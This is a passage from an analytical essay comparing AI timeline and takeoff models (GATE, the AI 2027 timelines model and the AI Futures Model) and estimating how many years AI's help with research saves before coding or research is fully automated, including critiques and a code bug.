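Two equations in *GATE* determine how fast hardware efficiency H and software efficiency S grow:

(dH/dt)/H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^(λ_H)

(dS/dt)/S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^(λ_S)

I_H and I_S are annual spending on hardware and software research, in dollars. The exponent λ determines how strongly progress responds to spending, and φ, like β in the standard research equation, determines how much harder further progress becomes. The constant θ is set so that the initial growth rates match 2025 estimates of 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. Progress also slows as each kind of efficiency approaches a ceiling. The default ceiling for software efficiency is 10,000 times its 2025 level.

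Neither equation includes researchers, human or artificial, or the share of research tasks that AI can do. A million dollars of software research has the same effect whether AI can do 10% or 90% of the economy's tasks, if software is at the same level. AI can speed up research only by increasing economic output or by giving the planner a reason to spend a larger share of it on research.

In GATE, AI automates only the tasks that produce the economy's output. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that both GATE and Davidson's model split software and hardware research into many tasks, but this is true only of Davidson's. A footnote in the GATE paper states that this release "does not allow for the AI automation of research". The footnote is about research that raises productivity in general, but the equations above show that AI doesn't automate AI research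 in GATE either.

*GATE* uses total spending because doing so avoids tracking human and AI labour separately and becomes more appropriate as research comes to depend less on people. A user who thinks human researchers will remain a bottleneck can lower λ.

The default λ already includes such a bottleneck. Epoch started from an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of human labour on progress in the chess program Stockfish, where it had the best data. It multiplied this by 0.35, because extra money buys a less than proportional increase in labour, and got 0.14. As AI took over research work, extra money would presumably buy labour more easily, so λ should rise back towards 0.4, but GATE keeps it at 0.14 throughout a run.

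With an exponent of 0.14, permanently doubling the research budget makes progress only 10% faster, since 2^0.14 is 1.10. Software progress that would have taken ten years at the old budget takes about nine. The values of φ and the ceiling don't change this result, because they determine how much total research is needed to reach a given level, and that total is the same for both budgets.

The long-run returns to research, λ/φ, are less clear because Epoch's paper and documentation give different figures. The documentation lists 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, the same as Davidson's figures. The exponents in the paper imply only about 1.8 and 0.44, because Epoch calculated φ from the original λ of 0.4 and then reduced λ to 0.14 without changing φ. Ignoring the ceiling, permanently doubling the software research budget has the same long-run effect as in Davidson's model if the documentation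 is right, and about a third of that effect if the paper is right. The online model presumably uses the higher figures, because the documentation lists λ/φ as one of the model's settings.

### Feedback through money and feedback through labour

The table uses GATE's default values to compare feedback through money with feedback through labour, which the model leaves out. It gives the largest possible rise in world output, compared with no automation, and the resulting speed-up in software progress, assuming that AI labour is unlimited on the tasks AI can do, capital stays fixed, and research receives a constant share of output. The last column gives the speed-up if, instead, AI does the same share of software research tasks, those tasks combine in the same way, and progress responds to research labour with the Stockfish exponent of 0.4.

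| Share of tasks AI does | World output | Software progress, sped up through money | Software progress, sped up through labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.05 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 1.17 times | 2.0 times |
| 75% | 9.8 times | 1.38 times | 4.1 times |

When AI can do half of all tasks, software progress is at most 17% faster if the research input is money, but could be twice as fast if it is labour. If capital has time to grow along with labour, the 17% rises to 28%. The labour column is also an upper limit, since it leaves out any shortage of computation for experiments. Even so, replacing labour with money removes most of the direct effect of automation on research.

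The planner's initial increase in AI spending has a larger effect than any of these gains through money. If research budgets rose by the same factor as total AI spending, more than sixtyfold, software progress would be about 1.8 times as fast from the first year. That speedup comes from the planner's knowledge of the future, so it should not be counted as time saved by partial automation.

Money also pays for chips, but in GATE the cost rises steeply when they are added quickly, because factories and their specialised equipment take time to build. Adding as many chips in a year as already exist costs ten times as much as it would without this added cost. If the planner then doubles the budget, it buys only 28% more chips. Extra output still helps, because chips accumulate over several years, but spending has diminishing returns on both routes from a richer economy to better AI.

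The feedback through money could still become large late in a run, but by then there is little time left to save. According to the launch post for *GATE*, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3% a year during the period of automation, and fastest when AI can do most tasks.

### Near-substitutes for a run without feedback

The paper, its parameter appendix, the launch post and the playground documentation contain no run with the feedback turned off, so GATE has no published figure for years saved. Several changes to the model come close to turning the feedback off, but each also changes something else.

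The most direct change would be to hold research spending at its starting level, $100 billion a year for hardware and $5 billion for software. AI's contribution to output could then pay for chips but no longer for research. This would also remove the planner's initial jump in research spending, which isn't feedback. Epoch's list of settings has no option for this, since the planner chooses the budgets.

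Users can lower the returns to research in two ways. Lowering λ makes progress less responsive to budgets. At the bottom of Epoch's range, doubling the budget speeds up progress by only 4%. But if λ/φ stays the same, φ falls too, so each advance adds less to the difficulty of the next. That brings full automation forward and offsets part of the delay from the lower λ. Lowering λ/φ while keeping λ fixed raises φ, which makes research harder with or without AI's help, so the later date would mostly reflect slower progress overall.

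GATE also has an optional setting, the R&D wedge, which represents companies spending less on research than a planner would because they capture only part of the benefit. Its default value when switched on is 8, so the planner sees each dollar of research as worth an eighth of a dollar. With λ at 0.14, this reduces the perceived speed of progress by about a quarter for a given budget. In the paper's description, the planner makes all its choices on this mistaken basis, and the model then calculates what happens if research works normally. Epoch AI says in its documentation that the wedge also lowers the actual returns. (The formula in both the paper and the documentation leaves out a division by the wedge, so taken literally it would raise the apparent return on an extra dollar of research.) In either version, the wedge acts from the first day, before AI has automated anything new, so it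 mainly reduces the planner's early spending.

Narrowing the effective FLOP gap comes closest to testing what partial automation contributes. With T fixed and a gap near zero, AI could do no new tasks until it could do all of them, so partial automation would add almost nothing to output. The planner would still have a reason to invest in reaching full automation, and the delay in reaching it would measure how much the income from partly automated work speeds it up. But Epoch's recommended range stops at 40% of the distance to full automation because, according to the paper, smaller gaps make automation jump too abruptly for the model to solve reliably. Comparing 40% with 80% would show how the gap affects the date, but both runs would still include partial automation.

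The problem with all these comparisons is that changing a setting also changes the planner's choices. The software works out a new path from 2025 onwards, including the years before the change has any direct effect. A cleaner test would keep the planner's original choices and simulate the economy again with AI's extra output excluded from the budgets for chips and research. Epoch already does something similar for the R&D wedge, fixing the planner's choices first and then simulating the results.

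Small differences between runs may be meaningless. The model runs in one-year steps, so it can't reliably measure a saving of a few months. Epoch AI also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best path, and advises users to change settings slightly and check whether the results jump.

### Greenblatt's review

In *Comments from Ryan*, his review of the paper for Epoch, Ryan Greenblatt objected to how GATE treats research. He spent about three hours on it and skimmed some sections. Several of his points were about things he said he couldn't work out, including how the model accounts for AI speeding up research as it becomes faster and more capable. After trying the online version, he suspected that no settings would reproduce his own view.

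The equations largely support his objection. A user can raise λ, but the higher value applies from the first day and doesn't depend on what AI can do. Epoch's argument that total spending suits a future with automated research doesn't answer the objection, because once AI can do research, each dollar should buy more research as AI improves, and GATE has no term for that increase.

Greenblatt also thought that the model in effect leaves out superhuman speed and quality, which he considered a fatal flaw. Each digital worker in GATE is equivalent to one human worker on a task. Better AI allows more digital workers to work on more tasks, but an AI with better research ideas than any person would make no difference. The important case for the wait until full automation is AI that becomes far better than people at part of research while still unable to do the rest. GATE omits that case, along with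 all other AI research labour.

Another objection is that GATE sets aside no computation for testing research ideas. It divides chips between training AI and running it, although Greenblatt believed that AI developers were using more computation for research than for training or useful deployment. The research budget could in principle cover experiments, but the default of $5 billion for software research is based only on the salaries of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each.

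GATE leaves experiments out of the starting budget, so it overstates how many times larger later budgets are. If the true starting figure were $50 billion, a given later budget would produce software progress about 28% slower than GATE calculates. But without a separate limit on experiments, the model also can't represent how a growing supply of chips helps researchers directly, so the omission biases the date in both directions.

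Greenblatt said GATE explains better than earlier models how automation earns money and how that money builds chip factories. But he questioned whether it lets AI change how quickly those factories are built. GATE uses the same formula for the cost of adding chips quickly, no matter how many of the economy's tasks AI can do.

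## The AI 2027 timelines model, April 2025

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the timelines model that accompanied it. As in Davidson's model, AI speeds up AI research directly, but the forecasters estimate the size of the speed-up themselves, whereas Davidson calculates it from the share of tasks that AI can do. A hand calculation from Lifland's central inputs suggests that the speed-up saves 1.7 or 3.2 years in the simpler version of the model, depending on how quickly AI learns to do longer tasks.

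The model forecasts when a Superhuman Coder (SC) will first exist inside the leading AI company. The company could use 5% of its computation to run 30 times as many copies of an SC as it has research engineers. Each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An SC need not be able to choose which experiments to run, so full automation here covers only the coding in AI research.

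### Extending the trend in task length

The simpler version, called time-horizon extension, starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The initial value is 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon. In METR's data, horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of about 4.5 months.

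The forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon an SC needs. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose 10 years, with an 80% range from 1 month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an AI that could reliably do six-month projects in a real company would be enough. He required a longer horizon on METR's tasks because they give clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were neither the best experts nor familiar with the code.

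Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes just over 16 doublings. Each doubling takes the same amount of time if growth is exponential, and 10% less time than the one before if growth is what the forecasters call superexponential. The theory behind superexponential growth is that long projects all draw on the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and growth that slows down a 10% chance.

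Superexponential growth describes how general progress in AI translates into longer tasks. It would apply even if people did all the research, so it isn't a form of R&D feedback.

The model adds about 4 months to the time for these doublings, because the system must also become fast and cheap enough to count as an SC. It then shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research, and subtracts 1.2 months because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they have released.

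### The formula for intermediate speed-ups

The forecasters call AI's help before SC "intermediate speed-ups". The code represents it with a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress, which rises as AI gets closer to SC:

m(x) = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^x

Here x is the fraction of the journey completed, m₀ is the multiplier at the start and m₁ is the multiplier once an SC exists. The journey's length is the number of months it would take at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that algorithms and computation each contributed half of AI progress in 2024, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, so overall speed is (m + 1)/2.

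The starting multiplier is about 1.1, based on Jurkovic's guess that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Lifland's median for the multiplier at SC is 8.5, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's median is 5.5. With Lifland's medians, overall speed rises from 1.05 times the 2024 rate at the start to 4.75 times at SC. The code simulates one day at a time, adding each day's progress and recalculating the speed, until the total reaches the amount needed for SC.

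### Dates with and without the speed-ups

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with Lifland's median inputs, this version puts SC in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. Both dates include the speed-ups. Lifland's May 2025 update to the supplement shows forecasts with and without them, but only as charts.

The inputs are simple enough to calculate the missing dates by hand. If the journey would take P months at the 2024 rate, the speed-ups reduce it to

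T = 2P × [1 − ln((1 + m₁)/(1 + m₀)) / ln(m₁/m₀)]

With multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, T is 0.52P, so the speed-ups remove nearly half of the wait. The table's calculations start in April 2025 and use the midpoints of Lifland's ranges, including a doubling time of 4.7 months, which he rounds to 4.5. The last three columns are hand calculations, not results from the published code.

| Growth in task length | Published date | With speed-ups | Without speed-ups | Years saved |
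|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | January 2027 | January 2027 | September 2028 | 1.7 |
| Exponential | September 2028 | September 2028 | November 2031 | 3.2 |

The calculation matches both published dates to the month, so it probably follows the code closely. The speed-ups save more time with exponential growth because they remove the same fraction of a longer wait.

These savings are relative to a baseline in which AI gives no help with research. If the baseline instead holds AI's help at the starting multiplier of 1.1, the savings fall slightly, to 1.5 and 2.9 years.

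The multiplier at SC affects the saving much more, and it is a judgement about a system that doesn't exist. Across Lifland's 80% range for the multiplier, the saving runs from about 10 to 28 months with superexponential growth, and from 1.7 to 4.4 years with exponential growth. Jurkovic's lower bar for SC and smaller final multiplier produce savings of about 14 and 21 months.

The table also leaves out a slowdown that Lifland and Jurkovic expect if SC takes too long. They assume that growth in computation halves from 2029, as investment becomes harder to increase, and that progress driven by human researchers halves from about 2028. Of the four runs in the table, only the exponential one without speed-ups lasts beyond 2028. If both slowdowns begin in January 2029, that run reaches SC in December 2034, and the saving rises from 3.2 years to about 6. Much of the saving would then come from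 reaching SC before growth in money and staff slows.

### The version with benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the model's second version, benchmarks and gaps. It starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then estimates how much more progress AI needs before it can do the coding at an AI company, which includes working in large codebases and without automatic feedback. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Intermediate speed-ups shorten this period too. His median date for SC was December 2028.

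The clearest published figure for years saved comes from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. It reports that removing the speed-ups from Lifland's original simulation delays the median date for SC by four years. Another reader who reran the code got a smaller delay, from about the start of 2029 to March 2031. The two may have used different versions of the code or removed the speed-ups in different ways.

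The expected slowdown could account for a large part of the four years. Applying the speed-ups by hand to Lifland's 42.5 months saves about 1.7 years. If AI reaches the RE-Bench target in early 2027 and the slowdowns take effect on schedule, the saving grows to more than three years, because the run without speed-ups spends most of its time in the slower period. This calculation uses only central estimates, whereas the simulation draws each gap from a wide range. A few very long gaps raise the total more than short ones lower it, so the simulated wait tends to be longer, which leaves more time for the speed-ups to cut.

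### Missing diminishing returns

The original model left out diminishing returns to research, so if AI doubled the speed of software research and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. The AI Futures Project later said it hadn't realised that the model made this assumption.

Lifland corrected it in May 2025, after feedback from another critic, Peter Johnson. The updated model calculates research effort from human labour, AI labour and computation. As in Davidson's model, each doubling of total research effort to date produces the same amount of progress. The correction delayed the median date for SC by 13 months in the time-horizon version and 8 months in the benchmarks-and-gaps version. Together with several smaller changes, it moved Lifland's medians from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first version and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second.

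The 13 and 8 months are only approximate measures of how much the original model overstated the effect of automation, because the same update changed how growth in human staff contributes to research. That change affects the date even without AI's help.

### The backcast and the bug

titotal tested the speed-up formula by running it backwards from 2025, a check known as backcasting. Nothing in the formula makes 2025 a special year, so it should also give sensible results for the years before. Run back to 2022 with Jurkovic's inputs, it implies that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than three years earlier. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. Further back the multiplier falls towards zero, as if AI had once held research back.

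In a first reply in June, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo said they hadn't looked closely at this part of the critique and that the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable to them. In December, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* blamed the poor backcast largely on a bug. The forecasters had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The code interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. The intended formula was

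m(x) = 1 + 0.1 × 75^x

The two formulas agree at both ends but differ greatly in between:

| Fraction of journey completed | Multiplier in the code | Intended multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| One quarter | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| One half | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Three quarters | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The bug gave AI too much influence early, when a speed-up saves the most time. The AI Futures Project estimates that fixing it moves the median date for SC about 9 months later. Using the intended formula in the hand calculation delays SC by 5 months with superexponential growth and 10 months with exponential growth. The speed-ups then remove 35% of the wait instead of 48%, and the savings in the first table fall from 1.7 to 1.2 years with superexponential growth and from 3.2 to 2.4 years with exponential growth. These lower figures still leave out diminishing returns.

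The corrected formula passes titotal's test, since its multiplier for 2022 is almost exactly 1. But it would pass with almost any final multiplier, because its values before 2025 are nearly flat. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that the final multiplier of 8.5 is right, and that multiplier largely determines the years saved.

titotal also compared the model's time horizons with METR's past measurements. With the bug, the exponential curve fitted the data moderately well and the superexponential curve fitted it poorly. Without the bug, the superexponential curve fits much better and the exponential one worse. The AI Futures Project called this improvement lucky, because it hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing. It also argued that a backcast shouldn't settle the matter, since METR's trend joins three benchmarks with different properties and the research multiplier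 has no measured history at all. That is a fair reason not to reject a model for a poor fit, but it also leaves the forecast of a steep rise in the multiplier without support from past data.

### How the shape of growth limits the saving

titotal's objection to the superexponential curve also affects the years saved. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. The curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then whether AI starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, and however long a horizon SC requires. Because the wait can't be much longer than four years, speed-ups that remove nearly half of it can't save much more than two, even if SC turns out to be far harder than Lifland assumed. Exponential growth sets no such limit.

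The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy each doubling is depends on what AI can already do. The project defended its assumption that growth could be superexponential and said it should have given that possibility more than a 45% chance. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that reaching an infinite horizon after a finite amount of progress requires faster than exponential growth.

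This argument is about where the curve ends, and it doesn't show that doublings were already getting 10% easier in 2025. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Past data therefore can't show whether the wait, before R&D feedback shortens it, is closer to three and a half years or to seven.

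### The two-year correction

Fixing all the problems that titotal and Johnson identified, and a few that the forecasters found themselves, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which gives December 2031 for SC with median inputs, five years later than the old model's superexponential run. The project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from automation before SC, and the rest to updated estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and a limit on progress from the compute available for experiments. Automation has a smaller effect partly because the new model adds diminishing returns and partly because it uses a lower multiplier before SC. The bug explains about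 half of the reduction in the multiplier. The other half reflects a change of view, since even the intended formula gave early systems a larger effect than the new model does.

The two-year figure is the change in automation's effect between the models, not the number of years that automation saves in either of them. Removing the speed-ups from the old model's superexponential run delays SC by only 1.7 years, so weakening them can't alone cause a two-year delay. Rounding may explain part of the mismatch. The successor's other changes probably explain more, because they lengthen the wait, and the same loss of speed adds more time when the wait is longer.

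## The AI Futures Model, December 2025 and its 2026 updates

The AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 timelines model at the end of December 2025. Like Davidson's model, it calculates AI's effect on research from the tasks AI can do. The AI Futures Project has published many dates from the model, but its December post and its April and August 2026 updates give none for a run in which AI doesn't help with research. A hand calculation from the model's equations suggests that, with central settings, AI's help brings full automation of coding forward by about half a year. The saving is larger for full automation of AI research. Changing the assumptions about the trend in task length moves the dates by much more than either saving.

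The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. ACs would get as much coding done as the staff would without AI, while working without people and using 5% of the company's computation. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described this milestone as the point at which the company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The AC is a less demanding milestone than the Superhuman Coder (SC) of the April 2025 model, which had to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research.

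The feedback in this model is narrower than in Davidson's. AI speeds up only software research, while human staff and computation follow schedules that the forecasters set in advance. Lifland notes that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### From effective compute to coding labour

In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective compute along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. AI also keeps getting more efficient at each task after first learning to do it, so the same chips supply more labour.

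The company has human coders and a fixed share of its computation for running AI coders. The model divides both among the tasks in whatever way produces the most. The labour on task i is

G_i = H_i + η_i × C_i

where H_i is human labour, C_i is computation and η_i is how much labour AI gets from a unit of computation. The value of η_i is zero until AI can do the task. Total coding labour is then

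L = [∫ G_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

Davidson's model combines tasks in the same way but sets ρ at −0.5. The AI Futures Model's value of −2 makes it harder for extra work on automated tasks to replace scarce work on the others. At that value, unlimited AI labour on a share x of tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − x)^1.5. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies coding labour by at most 2.8, compared with 8 at Davidson's value.

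### From coding labour to software progress

Like Davidson's model, this one includes a penalty for parallel work. It raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, so a hundredfold increase counts as tenfold. Experiment computation gets a milder penalty, with a power of 0.65. Writing M for coding labour and K for experiment computation after these penalties, the rate at which the company gets experiments done is

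X = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × M^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

This ρ is close to zero, the value at which the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Because it is slightly negative, it limits what extra coding labour can achieve with a given amount of experiment computation. That limit is one of the model's least certain inputs. The forecasters' 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times the present speed.

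The geometric midpoint of that range is about 20, which implies a weight α of roughly 0.63 for computation. The table uses that value to show how coding automation affects research when computation is fixed. The last column assumes the maximum gain in coding labour.

| Share of coding tasks AI does | Coding labour if AI only keeps pace | Coding labour with unlimited AI | Resulting speed of experiments |
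|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 32 times | 1.8 times |

In this model, a company with 32 times its former coding labour would get experiments done less than twice as fast. This is one reason partial automation saves less time than it did in the April 2025 model, which treated labour as the only input to software research.

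Research effort R is the speed of experiments multiplied by research taste, which measures how well the company chooses its experiments and learns from them. Software efficiency, S, then grows according to the standard equation with diminishing returns:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

With Lifland's median settings, β is about 0.315. If a company had always put in twice the research effort (R), its software would eventually be about nine times as efficient, or 3.2 doublings ahead. This figure isn't directly comparable with Davidson's 1.25 doublings, because R already includes the penalties for parallel work. Doubling the actual number of coders and chips gives between 1.6 and 2.1 doublings in efficiency.

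Better software raises effective compute, which moves AI up the automation curve and completes the feedback loop. In August 2026 the forecasters added a delay to this step by simulating the training of the leading AI system, because a better algorithm can't improve the system until the company trains it again. They added the delay to correct takeoffs that were too fast, but it also slightly weakens the feedback before AC.

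### How task length sets the date

None of these equations determines how much effective compute an AC needs. In December the forecasters estimated it from METR's time horizons.

The code first simulated how effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research. It used this simulation to match each released AI system, and its time horizon, to a level of effective compute. It then extended the relationship between time horizon and effective compute until the horizon reached the length that the forecaster thought an AC would need, which gave the effective compute for an AC. Finally, it fitted the automation curve so that AI could replace the coding staff at that level of effective compute and today's coding uplift matched the forecaster's estimate.

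The time horizon an AC needs is a matter of judgement, and the forecasters disagreed widely. In December, Kokotajlo's median was an 80% time horizon of 3 years of work, while Lifland's was about 125 years. If every doubling takes 5.5 months, which both then assumed was the current rate, reaching Lifland's threshold takes about two and a half years longer than reaching Kokotajlo's.

Measuring the years saved requires a run without feedback, and the simulation of human-only research is close to one. A user could take the effective compute at which the normal run reaches AC and find when the human-only simulation reaches the same level. The forecasters used that simulation only for calibration and published no AC date for it.

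The path also contained an error that grew as AI became more useful. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, the model had assumed that present progress was as fast as it would have been without AI. Suppose people alone would add 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute a year, AI's help raises that to 1.65, and task length doubles three times a year. Calibrating on the human-only path gives 0.5 OOMs per doubling instead of the correct 0.55. If an AC is ten doublings away, the model then underestimates the distance by 0.5 OOMs and predicts AC about four months too early. The August update corrected this error.

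The correction matters for any test of the feedback, because turning automation off and letting the software recalibrate could change the estimated requirement for AC. The runs with and without automation would then have different end points.

### Research taste

Coding automation lets a company run its experiments sooner. Research taste, the skill of choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results, determines how much the company learns from each one.

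In the model, human researchers' taste follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of taste). The median researcher has a taste of 1, and in the December version a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. AI's taste rises as a power of effective compute. AI takes over the decisions of any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across everyone.

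This averaging makes the benefit small at first. By hand calculation from the December settings:

| AI's research taste | Increase in the company's average taste |
|---|---|
| Median researcher | 12% |
| 90th percentile | 61% |
| 99.9th percentile | about 3.4 times in total |

With Kokotajlo's December settings, AI reaches the research taste of a median researcher around May 2030, some months after AC. Taste therefore adds perhaps a tenth to research effort up to AC. Most of the gain from taste comes between AC and SAR, as AI overtakes the better researchers and then matches the best.

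After AC, the strength of the loop depends mainly on whether taste improves fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns. With Lifland's December medians, each doubling of effective compute raises AI's taste by about 0.25 doublings, less than the 0.315 needed. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, successive doublings get faster instead.

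The forecasters had no direct measurements of how quickly AI's taste improves, so they based its growth on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other skills. Another weak point is that the model extends taste beyond human experience. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste, and nobody knows whether ideas that good exist. One commenter argued that taste comes from seeing the results of experiments and goes out of date as a field moves on, so it should depend on how many experiments AI has learned from, whereas in the model it depends only on effective compute.

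*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports some early evidence from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matches expert humans in taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results were still unpublished in August. Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and of how far the best researchers exceed the median in response. If the result also holds for real research decisions, AI is reaching expert-level taste before it fully automates coding, and it helps more before AC than the December settings imply.

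### The five-year move

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model reaches SC, the April 2025 milestone, in December 2031, five years later than the old model's superexponential run. The AI Futures Project divides the delay as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of task length | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before SC | 2 years |
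| Slower growth in the leading company's computation and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment computation as a separate input to research | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the first row comes from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland expected. The changes behind the rows interact, so the size of each row's effect depends on the order in which a modeller makes them. Experiment computation limits what AI coders can contribute, so some of the fourth row also reflects weaker feedback. The third row works the other way, because a longer wait gives the remaining feedback more time to act. Weaker feedback seems to account for between two and three of the five years.

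### An estimate of the years saved

The equations give a rough limit on the effect of removing AI's help. In the full model, coding uplift at AC is 32, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. After the penalty for parallel work, that is equivalent to coders working 5.7 times as fast. If experiment computation has grown tenfold by then, the same staff can run experiments about twice as fast with AI as without it. The gain is slightly larger than in the earlier table because coding is scarcer relative to computation. With another 12% from taste, AI multiplies total research effort by about 2.2.

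If AI had provided that entire boost from the start, then with β at 0.315, software would be at most 2.2^(1/0.315), or about 12, times as efficient as it would be without AI. That is a lead of 1.1 OOMs of effective compute. By the model's estimate, effective compute grew by about 4 OOMs in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 1.65 OOMs a year. At that rate, a research programme without AI would take 8 months to catch up, and at half that rate it would take 16 months.

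The same calculation for SAR uses a taste boost of 3.4 and leaves coding help at its AC level.

| Milestone | Boost to research effort | Largest possible lead | Catch-up time at the recent pace | Catch-up time at half that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 2.2 times | 1.1 OOMs | 8 months | 16 months |
| SAR | 6.8 times | 2.6 OOMs | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |

These are upper limits for the stated settings, because AI's help starts small. Lifland estimated the uplift in software research at 1.1 at the time of the December release. If the uplift rises to 2.2 over a five-year wait, with the part above 1 growing exponentially, and software supplies half the growth in effective compute, the saving at AC is 5 to 7 months.

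The baseline so far has been people doing all the research. Using a baseline with AI's help frozen at 1.1 lowers the limit at AC from 8 months to 7. The difference is small because the December settings include so little help at the start. The baseline would matter more with Kokotajlo's August estimate that AI already doubles coding speed.

The ceiling on how much unlimited coding labour can speed up work has a larger effect. Across its 90% range, from 2 to about 200 times present speed, the maximum AC saving at the recent pace ranges from 3 to 11 months. The saving could also be larger than the table shows in a run with a very late AC date, because computation would be growing more slowly by then and each order of magnitude would take longer to recover.

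In the April 2025 model, speed-ups removed nearly half the wait, however long it was. In the AI Futures Model, diminishing returns limit the software lead the company gains from AI's help. A longer wait still increases the saving, mainly because the same lead takes longer to close.

The limit more than doubles if the milestone is the replacement of researchers rather than coders. Two people using the same model and settings could therefore say that partial automation saves several months or a couple of years, depending on which milestone they mean. The larger figure includes the speed-up from ACs, which have fully automated coding but not research.

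### The shape of the time-horizon trend

The date of AC is far more sensitive to how task length grows with effective compute. The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much effective compute each doubling of task length requires compared with the previous doubling. If the factor is 1, task length grows exponentially, and if it is below 1, growth is superexponential.

Kokotajlo's December settings give AC in 2029. When he changed only the growth to exponential, the date moved to 2034. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's simplified model, found that changing this one factor could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Even setting it to 0.99, which makes growth barely superexponential, gives January 2040 with the website's original settings.

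This factor is separate from the feedback. By the estimates above, the feedback moves AC by less than a year and a half with central settings, which is too little to notice given the uncertainty about this factor. The model's sensitivity analysis supports this. The AC date depends most on this factor, the present doubling time of task length and the task length an AC needs, while the inputs that govern AI's contribution to research matter more for the period after AC.

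Kokotajlo cautioned that his comparison may exaggerate the delay because it keeps the requirement for AC fixed. Someone who thinks growth is exponential probably has a different idea of what a long time horizon means, and would choose a different requirement. The result also depends on the present doubling time. If it is about 4 months, as seen since 2024, he gets AC in 2030 even with exponential growth.

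He wasn't convinced that the faster pace would last. Companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts, and he expected progress to slow once this made up most of their training computation. He thought it possible but less likely that the recent acceleration was the start of superexponential growth, because other benchmarks that nobody expects to grow superexponentially had sped up too.

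A commenter on the December post objected that the argument from infinite time horizons concerns how the measurement behaves as capability grows, and gives no reason to think that an AC needs less capability. The forecasters replied that reaching a very long horizon is direct evidence that a system is an AC, but agreed that extrapolating coding uplift would be a reasonable alternative if better data existed.

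### Uplift as an input

In the December model, the forecaster's estimate of current coding uplift already set the early part of the automation curve. Since August 2026, forecasters can also use uplift to set how much capability an AC needs. Each forecaster now combines three methods for setting that requirement, based on uplift, company revenue and task length. They give uplift the most weight.

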